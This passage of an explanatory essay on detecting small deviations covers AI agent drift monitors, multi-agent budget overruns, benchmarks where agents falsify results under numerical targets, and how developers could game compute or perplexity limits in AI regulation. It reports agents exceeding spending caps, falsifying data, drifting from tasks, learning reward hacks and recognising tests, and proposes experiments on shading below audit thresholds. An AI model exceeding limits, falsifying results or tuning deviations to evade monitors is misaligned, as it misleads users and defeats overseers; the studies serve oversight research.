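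He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested a drift monitor on the actions of a real language model. They first tried nine measures of whether a single step looked suspicious. The best one could correctly rank a drifting example against a normal one 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then had a language model score the whole run on whether the agent had stayed within its role, kept to its goal and relied on proper evidence, which raised the figure to between 97% and 99%.

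Their main monitor has to work while the agent is still running. After each step, a language model describes what the agent did, and fixed formulas turn the description into a deviation score, u. The monitor adds this to a running total,

sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where γ determines how much of the old total carries over. Like the cumulative sum test, this lets small deviations add up to an alarm.

He and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 248 runs of office, financial and medical tasks, averaging about eight steps each. In 80 of them the agent did what the user had asked. In 81 it drifted from the task at a known step, for example by reading files it did not need. When either of the two larger models they tried described the steps in these runs, the monitor had an F1 score above 93% on every set of tasks and flagged at most 4.2% of the normal runs. The F1 score combines the share of drifting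 runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

In the other 87 runs, the agent appeared to stay on task but relied on weak evidence or kept working after it had finished. Such unnecessary work looks much like the extra checking a careful agent does. The median F1 score for these runs was only 18%. The monitor did best on computer tasks where it could see a finished result, and much worse when the agent was only reading financial or medical records.

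| Detector | What it measures | Data | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramil and colleagues | Change in response time | Made-up example | 0.27% of readings, if errors are normal |
| Burnat and Davidson | Gap between reported and true rates | Simulated companies filing 12 reports | About 5% of audits |
| Fernandez | Tool mix, risk and delegation, compared with a fixed record | Scripted agents, up to 1,000 steps | No figure |
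| He and colleagues | Departure from the agent's role, goal and evidence | 248 runs, about eight steps each | At most 4.2% of normal runs, with the two larger models |

The false alarm rates are not directly comparable, because they are variously per reading, per audit or per whole run. An agent that works for months gives a monitor far more chances to raise a false alarm than one that takes eight steps. If the 4.2% rate applied independently to every eight steps, a normal agent would have a 42% chance of setting off a false alarm within about 100 steps.

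### Overruns of degree

A tolerance band for spending applies when an agent spends $45 from a $40 budget, because the overrun is a matter of degree. It has little to do with forging a receipt, which breaks a different kind of rule. Experiments have found AI agents clearly exceeding limits that are a matter of degree, but it is less clear that any did so deliberately.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department in which five agents with different jobs deal with the same customer in turn. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit and must ask a finance agent to approve anything larger. Together they may pay the customer no more than $40.

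The agents exceeded the $40 cap in 47 of 60 runs, though each payment was within the paying agent's own limit. All ten language models the researchers tested did this at least once. The agents made larger payments under stronger pressure to perform well.

As with slow removals of plutonium, each amount passes and nobody tests the total. The total is much easier to measure here because the payments are exact and all appear in one ledger. The researchers used other AI agents to diagnose the problem and redesign the workflow. The total then stayed within $40 in all 20 new runs, though the researchers tested only one model.

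The results do not suggest that the agents were shading. They could look up earlier payments, but did so less often under stronger pressure. An agent that has not looked them up cannot know how far its payment will take the total over the cap.

Some overruns may come from ordinary unreliability. In tests with travel-planning agents, *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and faulty tools made agents more likely to break their constraints. The agents broke the user's explicit requirements more readily than common-sense ones, and could still produce plans that looked workable. An agent that exceeds a travel budget may simply have lost track of it.

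### Breaches of kind under numerical targets

Numerical targets can also lead an agent to falsify its results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios that test for this, nearly half of them in medicine and drug research. In one version of each scenario, the user orders the agent to achieve a result, for example by saying that an analysis must show statistical significance. In the other, the user only mentions what depends on the result. Comparing the two helps to show whether the agent falsifies results out of obedience or chooses to do so itself.

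Falsifying data to reach significance is a breach however small the change, but the size of the change can vary. An agent might alter just enough figures to pass the significance test, or it might invent a spectacular result. If we count each as one violation, we learn how often agents cheat but not whether they try to keep the cheating small. Measuring the size of the change would be more informative, as it was in the tax game, where GPT-4 mostly declared either all or none of its income.

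A goal without a fixed target may create less temptation. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put agents in charge of simulated coffee businesses and told them to maximise profit. It observed no misconduct in these runs, and no agent traded with or messaged its direct rival. Researchers could look for shading by setting a profit target just above, rather than far above, what an agent can honestly earn, so that a small misstatement would reach it. Companies face this situation when their earnings are a cent short of analysts' forecasts.

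Incident reports from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor place to look for small deviations. A company writes one after somebody notices a problem, and nobody has a reason to investigate a deviation inside the tolerance band. An agent that regularly runs 4% over budget probably will not appear in a report, though one that breaks into another computer may well. The number of dramatic incidents is therefore weak evidence of how common shading is.

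None of these studies shows an AI system deliberately keeping a deviation small enough to escape a monitor. The die-roll experiments showed that language models will sometimes cheat partially when asked to, but not that they will choose to do so because of how they are monitored.

Researchers could test for this by giving every agent the same $40 cap, then telling a randomly chosen half that auditors investigate totals above $45 and the other half that they investigate totals above $55. If the totals cluster just below $45 in one group and just below $55 in the other, the agents are responding to the audit threshold. An agent that had merely learned to spend about $45 during training would still do so when told the threshold was $55. Researchers would also need to rule out a misunderstanding, because an agent might take the audit threshold to be the real limit. Asking each agent afterwards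 what the cap was and whether it had kept to it would help, since an agent that stated the cap correctly but denied exceeding it is very unlikely to have misunderstood.

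## Numerical limits on AI development: training compute and capability

The European Union and California impose extra duties on developers whose AI models took more than a certain amount of computing power ("compute") to train. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers also agree on limits to how capable their models become. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

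### What the thresholds count

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Regulators measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

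California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 with a threshold ten times as high. Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations in training and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. An analysis for the California Legislature describes lighter publication duties for developers that exceed only the compute threshold.

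A developer may exceed either threshold by any amount if it accepts the duties that follow, but it has a reason to stay just under, just as a company has a reason to report a small profit rather than a small loss.

Both laws count compute used outside the main training run. The AI Act includes compute for any activity meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 includes compute for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good results) and other material modifications.

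Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a developer when its changes use more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 4 × 10²⁴. Three companies could each add 3.5 × 10²⁴ in turn and nearly double the total without any company passing a third. The criterion is indicative under the guidelines, so the Commission could still treat such a series of changes differently.

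### A developer near the line

Under both laws, the developer estimates its own compute. The Commission's guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. SB 53 does not specify a method or an error margin.

A common estimate for the main training run is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Generating text takes about 2 × N operations per token. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which it generated with another model of the same size, and then applies reinforcement learning:

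| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 10.2 × 10²⁴ |

The total is 2% over the EU threshold. If the developer forgot to count the synthetic data, it would report 9.8 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold. It could also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If it put that share at 36% when the true figure was 40%, it would get 9.2 × 10²⁴. Both errors are well within the 30% margin.

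The margin describes how accurate the estimate must be and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵. But if an estimate of 9.2 × 10²⁴ is accurate to within 30%, the true total could be anywhere from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. Only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ would put the whole range under the threshold. A developer that calculated its total in several defensible ways and reported the lowest would be shading, and the Commission would have trouble proving it.

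The AI Act reduces the reward for this. The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not. American auditors similarly cannot treat an error as harmless just because it is under 5% of profit. A model 2% over the threshold is also hardly more dangerous than one 2% under, so failing to catch this particular deviation would do little harm.

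### Powerful models below the threshold

A larger problem is that some of the most capable models no longer reach California's threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. He said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer.

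This does not look like avoidance. A developer trying to escape the law would aim just below the threshold, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes the low totals to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, while using huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. SB 53's definition does not mention experiments or synthetic data.

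Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a threshold cut tenfold would still cover it for roughly two years. California's Department of Technology is due to start advising legislators on the law's scope in 2027.

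### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, rather than by the effort that went into them. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

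Eight days later, on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers do not fall behind. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

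To calculate perplexity, you show a model some text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token before seeing it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and the perplexity is e^L. Suppose that a model gives the four correct tokens in a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.8. Lower is better, so the proposal would set a floor that models must stay above.

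OpenAI measures log-perplexity on part of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

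*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, a developer at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, which leaves little time to agree on a limit at that level. A measurement error of 0.01 equals about three weeks of progress at this rate, compared with more than five months at the old one.

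OpenAI acknowledges that these estimates depend on a small sample of held-out text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the sudden acceleration may be a measurement artefact, but expresses doubt about this. It also notes that developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

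### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own scores. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and so misses everything it gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

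| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also points to the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a challenge, and his limits would include other measurements, so the comparison is strongest as an argument against a limit on perplexity alone.

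Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure. Under a floor, a developer would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. It could change the end of pretraining or train the model partly for another objective. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. A developer could lower a model's score on a broad capability index only by making the product worse or lying about the results.

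A developer might need only a small change to raise a model's average loss enough to hide its capability. Suppose a developer trains its model to give one token in every thousand a probability of one in a trillion, instead of the usual 1/2. This adds about 27 to the loss on that token and about 0.027 to the average loss, which is nearly the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the stronger unreleased model. Users might never notice the change. An inspector who looked at the loss on each token would notice it, but a developer could probably find a less obvious method.

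In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model of emissions tests, a stricter pass mark offsets cheating only if cheating is costly. A stricter perplexity limit would therefore solve the problem only if inspectors could make cheating costly.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in one can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. He cites misalignment scores from automated audits of four models as evidence that strong pretraining is safer. The models had the same training after pretraining, and their scores, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the largest.

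Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise a test, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not directly test what a developer would do under the limit.

OpenAI has the opposite worry. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI found that as perplexity falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects AI monitors to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

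### Whether an imperfect limit is still worth having

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept most of these criticisms but still favour the proposal. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. They think a number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that people would probably notice blatant cheating and could amend the rule. The limit is incomplete because it leaves out reinforcement learning, but it is not harmful unless it replaces something better.

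They also give an extreme example of gaming, in which a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They therefore want a third party to judge compliance, with technical auditors who would read the training code and data and briefly retrain models to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, because a developer might have good reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token, which would worsen the model's perplexity as a side effect.

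The limit could also become harder to enforce over time. Developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using fully, so breaking it after a year could put a developer much further ahead than breaking it after a month. As in the single-reading test, tripling the gain from each unit of deviation would triple the penalty needed to deter slight shading. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict the development of new pretraining methods as well.

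Anthropic's alternative keeps perplexity as an early warning and adds a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all of these than perplexity alone. But the developers would have to agree on several thresholds instead of one, and on what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

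Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, which they cannot do with any of these measures. The chips are also expensive and use a lot of power, so a very large run is hard to hide. A compute threshold is therefore useful for deciding which developers to examine, where a 30% error does little harm, but much less useful for deciding when a model has become too capable.

### Checking what developers declare

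SB 53 relies on companies to choose and disclose their safety practices and gives government bodies power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says this approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, summary). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the main duties begin.

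In November 2026 California published recommendations for tighter AI oversight. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

Outsiders can estimate training compute only roughly. Epoch AI, a research group that works from published details, treats even its confident estimates as accurate only to within about a factor of three. If it estimates 5 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, a range that includes California's threshold.

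Inspectors with access to the chips could do better. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random selection, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced each snapshot.

An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. Suppose the run takes 3% of a company's total chip time. If the company hides the whole run, about 100 random snapshots give inspectors a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if the company declares the run as 3% of its chip time when the true share is 3.3%, inspectors would need about 29,000 snapshots to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference by counting how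 many show the run, with a 5% false alarm probability.

Training records would help with the smaller deviation. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to check that the recorded steps lead to the saved model, then calculate the operations from the records. They would still have to decide whether work done elsewhere, such as generating synthetic data, belonged in the total. As with Soviet nuclear tests, more readings would not correct a mistake in how the monitor converts them into the quantity the rule limits.

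Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They will monitor measurements including how the company divides its compute. This should make a false declaration riskier, though a company that can end the arrangement has some of the power over its evaluators that Gujarat's factories had over their pollution auditors.

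### How far companies have kept their promises

Sixteen AI companies have made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and to protect model weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy). Fifteen of the companies signed up in 2023 and one in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed list of criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

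Scores differed widely between commitments. On protecting model weights, the companies averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The scores measure only the public evidence that the researchers found, so a company that scored zero might protect its weights well but keep the details secret from thieves.

Numerical promises can be hard to check, although partial compliance should be easier to score with them than with vague wording. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. An embedded evaluator could confirm the day training began, but the length of the delay also depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have started.
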